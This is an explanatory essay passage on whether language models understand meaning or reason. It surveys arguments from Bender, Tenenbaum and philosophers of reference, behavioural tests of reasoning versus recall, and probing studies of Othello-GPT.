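Whether A would notice that the octopus doesn't know what words refer to is a separate question. Bender and Koller think she would, because people constantly find new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. That would be true if the octopus only memorised, but theirs also generalises by working out which words can replace each other. If A and B had often discussed spears, traps and wild boar, the octopus might combine what they said into good advice about the bear without having seen a stick. Today's chatbots can usually give sensible advice in such a case.

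Two of Bender and Koller's other examples isolate the problem of meaning better. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, but on no data from running them, and then has to execute a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and say this is their point, since the training data doesn't connect programs to their execution or words to images.

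Bender and Koller also mention the objection that programs on GitHub often come with unit tests, which specify what output a piece of code should give for a certain input. They accept that a learner could get some of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It isn't clear why developers would need to do this. If a test gives 1, 2, 3 as the result of sorting 3, 1, 2, a model that predicts a different result is penalised in training, and working out what the code does is one way to avoid the penalty.

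### The parrot paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the problems with very large models, such as biased training data that nobody has documented. The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in its explanation of why people take a model's output for meaningful communication. People in conversation keep track of what the other person knows and wants. They do something similar when they read a stranger's writing, and they can't help doing it with a machine's. The paper therefore attributes the coherence of the text to the reader's interpretation. It describes the model itself as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning".

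They describe a case where this habit caused harm. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and Israeli police arrested him after an automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent enough to seem like something he had meant.

Part of their evidence comes from tests of earlier models. BERT, a Google model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. This was good evidence about BERT, but models have changed so much since then that newer models need their own tests.

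Bender, Gebru and colleagues also argue that a language model's text can't be grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The absence of a listener is a reason to doubt that the model intends anything, but it has little bearing on whether a network could form a world model (an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged) by learning to predict descriptions of that part.

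### Thinking before language

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, has a different reason for doubting that language is enough. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) holds that intelligence begins with the ability to model a changing world and choose actions that achieve one's goals. Mice have this ability without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Children have it before they can speak, and it helps them learn language quickly. Language then greatly extends what they can think about. Companies that build language models work in the opposite order, starting with simple mechanisms that learn to predict patterns and hoping that world models and reasoning will emerge.

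Tenenbaum thinks this explains why models are so uneven. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the AIME, one of the hardest American school mathematics contests, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

He and his colleagues have also built small systems that work in the order he recommends. In one experiment, people judged whether bumping a table would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. A program that simulated the physics of the scene predicted their judgements well. When people read a description of the blocks instead of seeing a picture, the researchers used a language model only to translate the description into a simulation. Running that simulation predicted people's judgements almost as well.

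The experiment supports the view that people think about blocks by simulating them. It doesn't show that a network trained on text can't learn to simulate, and Tenenbaum calls the industry's approach a bet worth pursuing. Many current models can also write and run simulations, so his objection applies less to models with tools than to models without them.

### Four meanings of "it only predicts the next token"

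People who say that a language model only predicts the next token may be making any of four claims.

| Subject | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers trained the model only to predict text | True of pretraining, but not of later training |
| Output | The model produces one token at a time from a set of probabilities | True |
| Mechanism | Inside, the model only uses patterns in which words occur together | Requires evidence about the model |
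| Limit | No such model can understand or reason | Depends on the mechanism and on what the words mean |

The claims about training and output are easy to verify, and they sound as if they establish the rest. *Parrots vs. Sparks*, the Computer History Museum's account of a debate it staged between Bender and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, asks whether chatbots really understand or are "just a mass of data and calculations" that simulates understanding. This question assumes that no calculation could amount to understanding, so a reader who knows that a model consists of calculations will think the answer is obvious.

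We can infer little about how a model chooses its tokens from the fact that it produces them one at a time. A prisoner tapping out messages on a pipe makes one knock at a time whether he is reciting a nursery rhyme or planning an escape. The training objective doesn't determine the model's method either. After three heads in the coin example, a model can assign a probability of 17/18 to another head by looking it up in a table of counts or by inferring which kind of coin it is, and the penalty is the same for both methods.

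A sceptic who argues from how language models are trained to a limit on what they can do needs two premises. The first is that training on text prediction can produce only a store of word patterns, and the second is that such a store can't understand or reason. The second is plausible for the language models of the 1990s, which chose each word by looking at the previous few. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether training on prediction can produce anything more than word patterns.

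If the store is a literal list of phrases, the premise is false, because almost any long passage is new to the model and it has to generalise. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* makes a similar point by denying that language models are Markov chains, processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. This is poorly put, because a language model does fit that definition if its whole input counts as the state, though fitting it does not explain how the model calculates its probabilities. If a sceptic instead uses "pattern" to cover every kind of generalisation, some patterns might be rules of arithmetic or logic, and using them could be reasoning.

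Evidence for the premise could include a mathematical proof that prediction can't produce certain abilities, experiments in which models fail whenever a familiar problem is reworded, or studies of the networks' internals that find only associations between words. Bender and Koller offer something like a proof, but its conclusion is about meaning rather than abilities. In 2020, they discussed systems that were learning to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who takes the second option can keep the argument whatever models achieve, but can't use it to predict what models will fail at.

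### What later training adds

In her reply to Harper in The Argument, Kelsey Piper disputes the claim about training. When she asked GPT-2 who was president in 1880 and added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated the instruction as part of the text and continued with a story about a Mrs Taylor. A modern chatbot attempts the poem. It can also write surprising sentences on request, which would be odd if it could only produce the most likely next word. Piper thinks it would be more accurate to call such a system a machine for finding the response its creators would approve of most.

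One of Piper's readers objected that later training only shifts the model's predictions, and that almost all its information still comes from pretraining. The reader is right that the model still draws tokens from probabilities, but "prediction" is a misleading word for this once rewards have shaped those probabilities. Piper's comparison doesn't show how much of a chatbot's ability comes from later training, because GPT-2 is also far smaller than current models.

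Later training matters more for the octopus argument than either of them mentions. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and say their argument doesn't cover systems that also train on tasks such as reading comprehension. Developers now run the programs a model writes and reward the model when they work, which provides the connection between code and behaviour that the Java example left out. Training on captioned pictures connects the word "dog" with what dogs look like. Human ratings are at least indirect evidence of what people wanted when they asked a question. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn meaning from such additions, to the extent that the additions reflect what people intend to communicate. Applying their conclusion to a current model therefore requires a new argument that these additions aren't enough.

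### Are people next-token predictors too?

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks that critics confuse levels of description. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either. Similarly, a network trained to predict tokens need not work internally by tracking which word usually follows which. Alexander cites research showing that Claude decides where to break a line of text by using a geometric calculation to track its position in the line, even though a line break is itself a token.

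Alexander also compares AI systems with the brain. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. A person who meets a tiger, for example, uses what they know about tigers to predict what they will see and hear. If people develop their model of the world this way, Alexander sees no reason to say that people think while AI systems merely predict.

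Alexander calls the resemblance very close but not exact, and leaves the differences between tokens and sense data for another occasion. One important difference is that light from a tiger reaches the eye directly, while a sentence about a tiger depends on what a writer noticed, believed and chose to mention. Another is that people can test their predictions by acting. A child who wonders whether a tower of blocks will fall can push it, but pretraining only exposes a model to the results of other people's experiments. Tenenbaum rejects the comparison because he denies that world models simply emerge from predicting sensory data. He thinks brains are built to form them from the start.

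Evolution must have produced that built-in ability, so Tenenbaum's view leaves open whether a long enough search through possible networks could produce something similar. Alexander's point about levels also doesn't depend on the comparison to brains, because the example of evolution shows that a system can acquire abilities that its training objective doesn't specify. It doesn't show that language models have acquired any particular ability, and Alexander's claim that their thoughts probably look like a world model is a prediction about what researchers will find.

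### Can a model's words refer to anything?

The octopus may be able to talk about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a word's reference depends largely on its history in a community of speakers. This view, externalism, goes back to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, recounts one of their examples. Luke's only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence he read, which falsely claims that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he is still talking about Peano, because his use of the name goes back to Peano himself. The words in a model's training data have similar histories, so perhaps the model's words also refer.

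Gary Ostertag objects that, in Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must also *intend* to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. He adds that history alone doesn't determine what a word refers to. Every past encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen, since water molecules contain it, yet "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve the problem, because what they call water varies with the experiment.

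The oxygen example is as much a problem for theories of human reference as for those of machine reference, and Ostertag doesn't conclude that models' words can't refer. He accepts that they could if models can have the right intentions, or if those intentions are unnecessary, as some philosophers believe. Baggio and Murphy answer Mandelkern and Linzen in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They argue from the opposite school, internalism, whose followers look for meaning in the speaker's mind instead of the word's history.

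In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill try to explain meaning without relying on reference. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role, or how it relates to other concepts. Someone who knows that water contains oxygen, freezes into ice and puts out fires can tell "water" from "oxygen" by these relations. Piantadosi and Hill think that a model has captured an important part of what the words mean if its internal states relate to each other in similar ways. They add that the training objective alone can't show whether this is the case, so researchers have to examine the internal states.

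Bender and Koller had already answered a version of this view. They accept that networks learn which words are similar, but regard similarity as only a weak reflection of meaning. They cite Stevan Harnad's example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every unknown word is defined by other unknown words.

How much this matters depends on the subject. Suppose A and B also play chess by telegraph. The octopus could work out the rules from the messages and learn to win without ever seeing a board. It would be strange to say it didn't understand chess, because the rules define what a bishop is, and the game doesn't require physical pieces. Much of mathematics is like chess in this respect. But no set of relations between words can teach the octopus what a coconut tastes like or enable it to pick one out of a pile of fruit.

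Luke's case also shows that people can refer to something they understand very little about. His words refer to Peano, but he couldn't answer a single question about Peano's work. Showing that models' words refer would therefore not show that models understand much, and models could be excellent at chess even if their words didn't refer.

### How the sceptics answer now

Bender has not changed her position as models have improved. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that a chatbot "does not actually answer your questions" and can't make mistakes or make up facts. They object that saying it does these things hides the limitations of what they call probabilistic automation systems, which they consider fundamentally different from human cognition. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender also denies that "artificial intelligence" names a coherent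 set of technologies. If she is right, asking whether "AI" as a whole has become intelligent makes little sense.

If answering a question requires an intention to inform the listener, a chatbot without intentions can't answer one, even if every ferry departure time it gives is correct. A passenger who wants to catch the ferry may not care. Intent still matters in practice, because a person who gives a false answer is responsible for it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues worried that machine-made text would enter conversations with nobody accountable for it. But a company could accept legal responsibility for everything its chatbot writes without changing how the model works.

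Other defenders of the parrot description defend a more modest version of it. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, a February 2026 essay, accepts that newer training methods have improved models significantly and that millions of people find them useful. It keeps the description because a model's input and output are still language and it chooses its words by probability. This version describes the form of the output and is compatible with high ability. Bender and Margaret Mitchell, another author of the 2021 paper, objected to the essay's account of their intentions and to the label "AI skeptics".

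Reasoning is easier to separate from intent than understanding is. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. This definition doesn't require the reasoner to mean anything by the steps or to have seen what they refer to. The article reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. Sceptics can no longer say that predicting tokens makes such results impossible, but they can still doubt that the steps a model writes down are the ones that led to its answer.

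## Do tests of behaviour show reasoning or recall?

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned or recalled, because a model trained on thousands of copies of a problem could produce the same output either way. Researchers therefore change the problem so that the same steps still solve it but the wording, the rules or the answer is less familiar. Accuracy should fall if the model was relying on recall and stay about the same if it was following the steps.

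Psychologists have long used this method on animals. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answers, the horse failed, because it had been reacting to small movements the questioners made without noticing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites the horse as a warning in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should adapt the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

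### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "ferry" becomes "gfssz", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "hgtta". Anyone who can decode one can decode the other by counting back. But some shifts appear in writing much more often than others. A shift of 1 is the usual textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

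McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that models trained on internet text would do better at tasks that are common in that text. They gave GPT-4 100 ordinary sentences encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts, told it the shift, and showed it one example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2 and no more than 3% with any other shift.

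They found similar gaps in other pairs of tasks:

| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Rarer task | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit (9/5 *x* + 32) | 33% | Calculate 7/5 *x* + 31 | 0% |

Sorting numbers is a useful check because ascending and descending order are about equally common in web text. GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other.

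The probability of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues give the same explanation as for the coin example, that a model unsure how to decode the letters falls back on its prior, which favours what people usually write. Given a message with a shift of 12 that decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

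McCoy and colleagues made GPT-4 answer without first writing out its reasoning, and they claimed only that rare tasks are harder for such models, not impossible. A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. They report that it joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time and did about equally well on the common and rare versions of every original task pair they tested.

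The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1-preview sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Training on reasoning had therefore removed most of the effect of unfamiliar tasks, but the model still did better when the answer was likely text.

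### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which works like base 10 except that each column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The result is 63, while the same digits in base 10 give 62.

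GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so it had mostly understood the instruction. It did better in base 16 (74.0%), which is further from ordinary arithmetic than base 9 but much more common in computing. Another task used an invented version of the programming language Python that counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy at working out what a program would do fell from 73.5% in ordinary Python to 24.8% in the invented version.

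Wu and colleagues think reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, and they didn't conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting. It performed above chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did better on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the altered one, as one would expect if part of the skill transferred. Giving GPT-4 sixteen worked examples raised its base-9 accuracy to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that altered tasks may be slightly harder in themselves, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average.

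Joining the second letters of words is a similar test, and o1-preview had almost mastered it by 2024. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a harder test of this kind because the player has to discover the rules, but leading models were finishing nearly all of them by late 2026. GPT-4's scores are therefore evidence of the limits of 2023 models rather than of a permanent limit of language models.

### New numbers in old questions

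Recall is a particular worry with popular benchmarks because the questions, or close copies, often end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 questions on a test and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 20 + 48 = 68, but would score only 60 on 100 new questions of the same kind.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, checked for this by turning 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times. In other versions, they added two clauses that made the problem longer, or one clause that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. These are four of the 25 models they tested:

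| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the best models. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the typical new set, which may indicate contamination. But they acknowledge that these drops are not statistically significant under the test that some critics prefer.

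The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model that has learned to use every number will use the five as well.

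Some of the other questions are less clear. One is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Mirzadeh and colleagues count the donation as irrelevant, but a careful reader might reasonably subtract the donated items, as o1-preview did. They also say that a change of names wouldn't confuse a child who understood the mathematics, but they assumed this rather than testing it.

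They concluded that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. The table supports this better for the small models than for o1-preview, whose scores barely fell on longer problems. Later scores on such tests need some caution because the templates are public, so developers could train models on questions generated from them. ARC Prize believes this happened with its grid puzzles.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

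Contamination was also one reason Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed Apple paper. They had noticed that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one but models did worse, possibly because the models had trained on the 2024 questions. Puzzles also let researchers raise the difficulty gradually without changing the rules, and a program can check every move.

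They used four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a row by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
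- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with versions that answer directly. They tested each model 25 times on each puzzle size. The direct versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and reasoning helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

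Near the point of collapse, the models also began to reason less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The length of the solution was a poor guide to difficulty. Claude almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have had little practice with them. If so, this is the same effect of familiarity that McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers.

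### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied within days that the experiment had measured the wrong thing. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet Apple's program marked models as failing those puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Writing out each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed.

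The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, because the final list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argues that the models stopped early when they could have continued, and cites an output in which a model described the pattern and then wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short. Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The programs were nearly always correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

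In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the collapse in River Crossing already began at three pairs, and models that failed the eight-disk tower typically made an illegal move around move 40. A model that was only shortening its output wouldn't break the rules. They also defended the ban on programs. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise whose solutions probably appear in the training data, so a model could write one from memory. Lawsen's test therefore shows that the models could express the solution compactly, but it is weak evidence against recall.

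### Can small errors produce a collapse?

A system that follows the right procedure can still fail at a long task if it makes occasional errors. If each move is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting all *L* moves right is *p<sup>L</sup>*.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if 99.9% of moves are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
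| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks, although the ability to make a single move never changes. But the simple formula can't fully explain the results. A model that makes its first mistake around move 40 has an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move, and would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time at that rate. Claude solved it almost every time, so its error rate must have grown with the size of the puzzle.

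Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. At each step of a repetitive task, a transformer has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter and ignore many similar ones. They propose that slight inaccuracies in this selection add up as the text gets longer, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* simplifies to

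1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>.

With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a solution length of 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the solution length, so adding three disks would take a model from almost always succeeding to almost always failing.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. The formula fitted most of the results well, was off in a consistent way on some, and failed completely on one task until they changed the task. They present their account as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. The good fit supports their account of the models' errors, but fitting a curve with two adjustable numbers can't prove what happens inside the network.

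A more recent study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy again dropped sharply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Utsho and colleagues assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so they take the sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching. But they also give the formula *p<sup>L</sup>*, which predicts a sudden drop for any system that makes occasional slips. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the results don't show whether or where the newest models would fail.

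Software around a model can also catch slips. If three independent runs, each right 99% of the time, vote on every move, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built around language models, and tests it on the Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. This doesn't show that a single model could solve a tower that size in one attempt, but a person solving one would also want a way to check for mistakes.

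### Answers that were in no training text

The opposite approach is to look for correct answers that a model could not have memorised. Open problems in mathematics are ideal for this, because nobody had written down the answer when the model was trained.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid of points spaced one unit apart has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the grid until a chess knight's move is one unit long raises the count to 288. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than such grids as *n* grows, and that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below *n*<sup>1+ε</sup>. Disproving this requires arbitrarily large arrangements that exceed the bound for some fixed ε. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according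 to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

This result is especially hard to explain as recall, because the familiar answer was wrong. The conjecture could appear in the training data only as an open problem, and Erdős himself expected it to be true. When GPT-4 was unsure of a cipher, it tended towards the text people usually write. A model that favoured the familiar answer in the same way would have tried to prove the conjecture.

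By July 2026, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn each point into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

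One checks such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check is extremely quick, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the example. For example, a polynomial in three variables of degree 5 or less has up to 56 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has up to 168. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3<sup>168</sup>, or about 10<sup>80</sup>, maps to try.

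These results rule out retrieval of a stored answer, and Tao's remark makes blind trial and error an implausible explanation for the second result. A model may still have combined remembered methods in a new way, but human mathematicians do this too.

It is less clear how far the skill extends beyond problems with checkable answers. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct calculation or a valid formal proof, and anyone can discard a failed attempt at a counterexample. No such check exists for deciding whether an experiment is worth running or whether a chart will mislead its readers. Models that excel at mathematics still fell short of Epoch's standards when they attempted its staff's work. It is also hard to tell from announcements of solved problems how often models fail at similar ones.

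### Familiarity affects people too

People fail on unfamiliar tasks in the same way that language models do, so these failures are weaker evidence that the models don't reason. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people get it wrong.

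In another version of the task, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 22 and 16. Most people correctly turn over the beer and the 16. The logic is the same, but the situation is familiar. By the standard of the cipher experiments, this success would count as evidence that people were recalling how such rules work, but few would conclude that people can't reason.

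Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people, unlike the models they tested, could handle unfamiliar conditions well if they had enough time, but they didn't test people on their tasks. Later models that had time to reason also improved greatly on unfamiliar tasks, so extra time doesn't clearly separate people from machines.

Uneven performance is compatible with both accounts of language models. A system that reasons will do better on material it has practised more, and so will one that recalls a great deal and adapts it to new cases. More varied tests can rule out the crudest kinds of recall. A model could add any two two-digit numbers in base 9 by looking up the answer in a stored table of all 5,184 pairs, but that table wouldn't cover three-digit numbers. If the model adds those correctly too, it must be using a more general procedure. It might add digit by digit in base 9, carrying at nine,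 or it might convert the numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back. Both methods give the same answers, so test scores alone can't show which one the model uses.

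## What do the internal workings of language models show?

To find out which method a model uses to add in base 9, researchers have to examine what happens between the prompt and the answer.

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which every layer reads and updates. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, unlike the network's weights. Anyone who has the weights can record the activations, but nobody assigned them meanings, so a raw recording is unreadable.

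### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a network has learned to continue a ferry company's log, which never mentions whether the summer or winter timetable applies. To find out whether the network represents the season, a researcher runs it on 1,000 extracts, records the activations at one layer, and looks up the season of each extract in the company's files. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the season from the activations for 800 of the extracts, and tests it on the other 200. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts summer if the total is above zero. If the probe gets 195 of the 200 right, the activations contain information about the season.

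But the network may not use that information. The activations also retain some information about the departure times in the extract, and a powerful probe could infer the season from that alone. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights to see how much the probe can extract from the retained input information alone.

The other basic method is intervention. The researcher changes the activations until the probe reads "winter" instead of "summer", then runs the remaining layers and checks the output. If the network now predicts winter departures, its predictions depend on that representation. If nothing changes, the probe has found information that the network does not use. Intervention is stronger evidence than probing because it tests for a cause, while probing finds only a correlation. Researchers need a control, such as a random change of the same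 size, because any large disturbance will alter the output.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on a network that plays Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves names only the squares, so working out a disc's colour requires following the whole game.

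The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the result.

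A probe with one hidden layer then classified each square as empty, black or white. It was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. For the intervention, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe classified one square differently, which changes which moves are legal. Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play.

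Linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%, because researchers had trained them to detect whether a disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work when they are trained to detect "mine" and "theirs" instead. The player to move alternates, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, and the representation that a linear probe for "black" has to read reverses each turn.

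Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the premise that training on prediction can produce only a store of word patterns. It resembles the octopus that learns chess by telegraph, but here researchers found the model's internal representation of the board and changed it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the study with seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reached a similar conclusion. But Othello has exact rules and only 64 squares, so these results don't show how well a model trained on ordinary text represents subjects that are larger or less rule-bound.

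### Beliefs as points in a triangle

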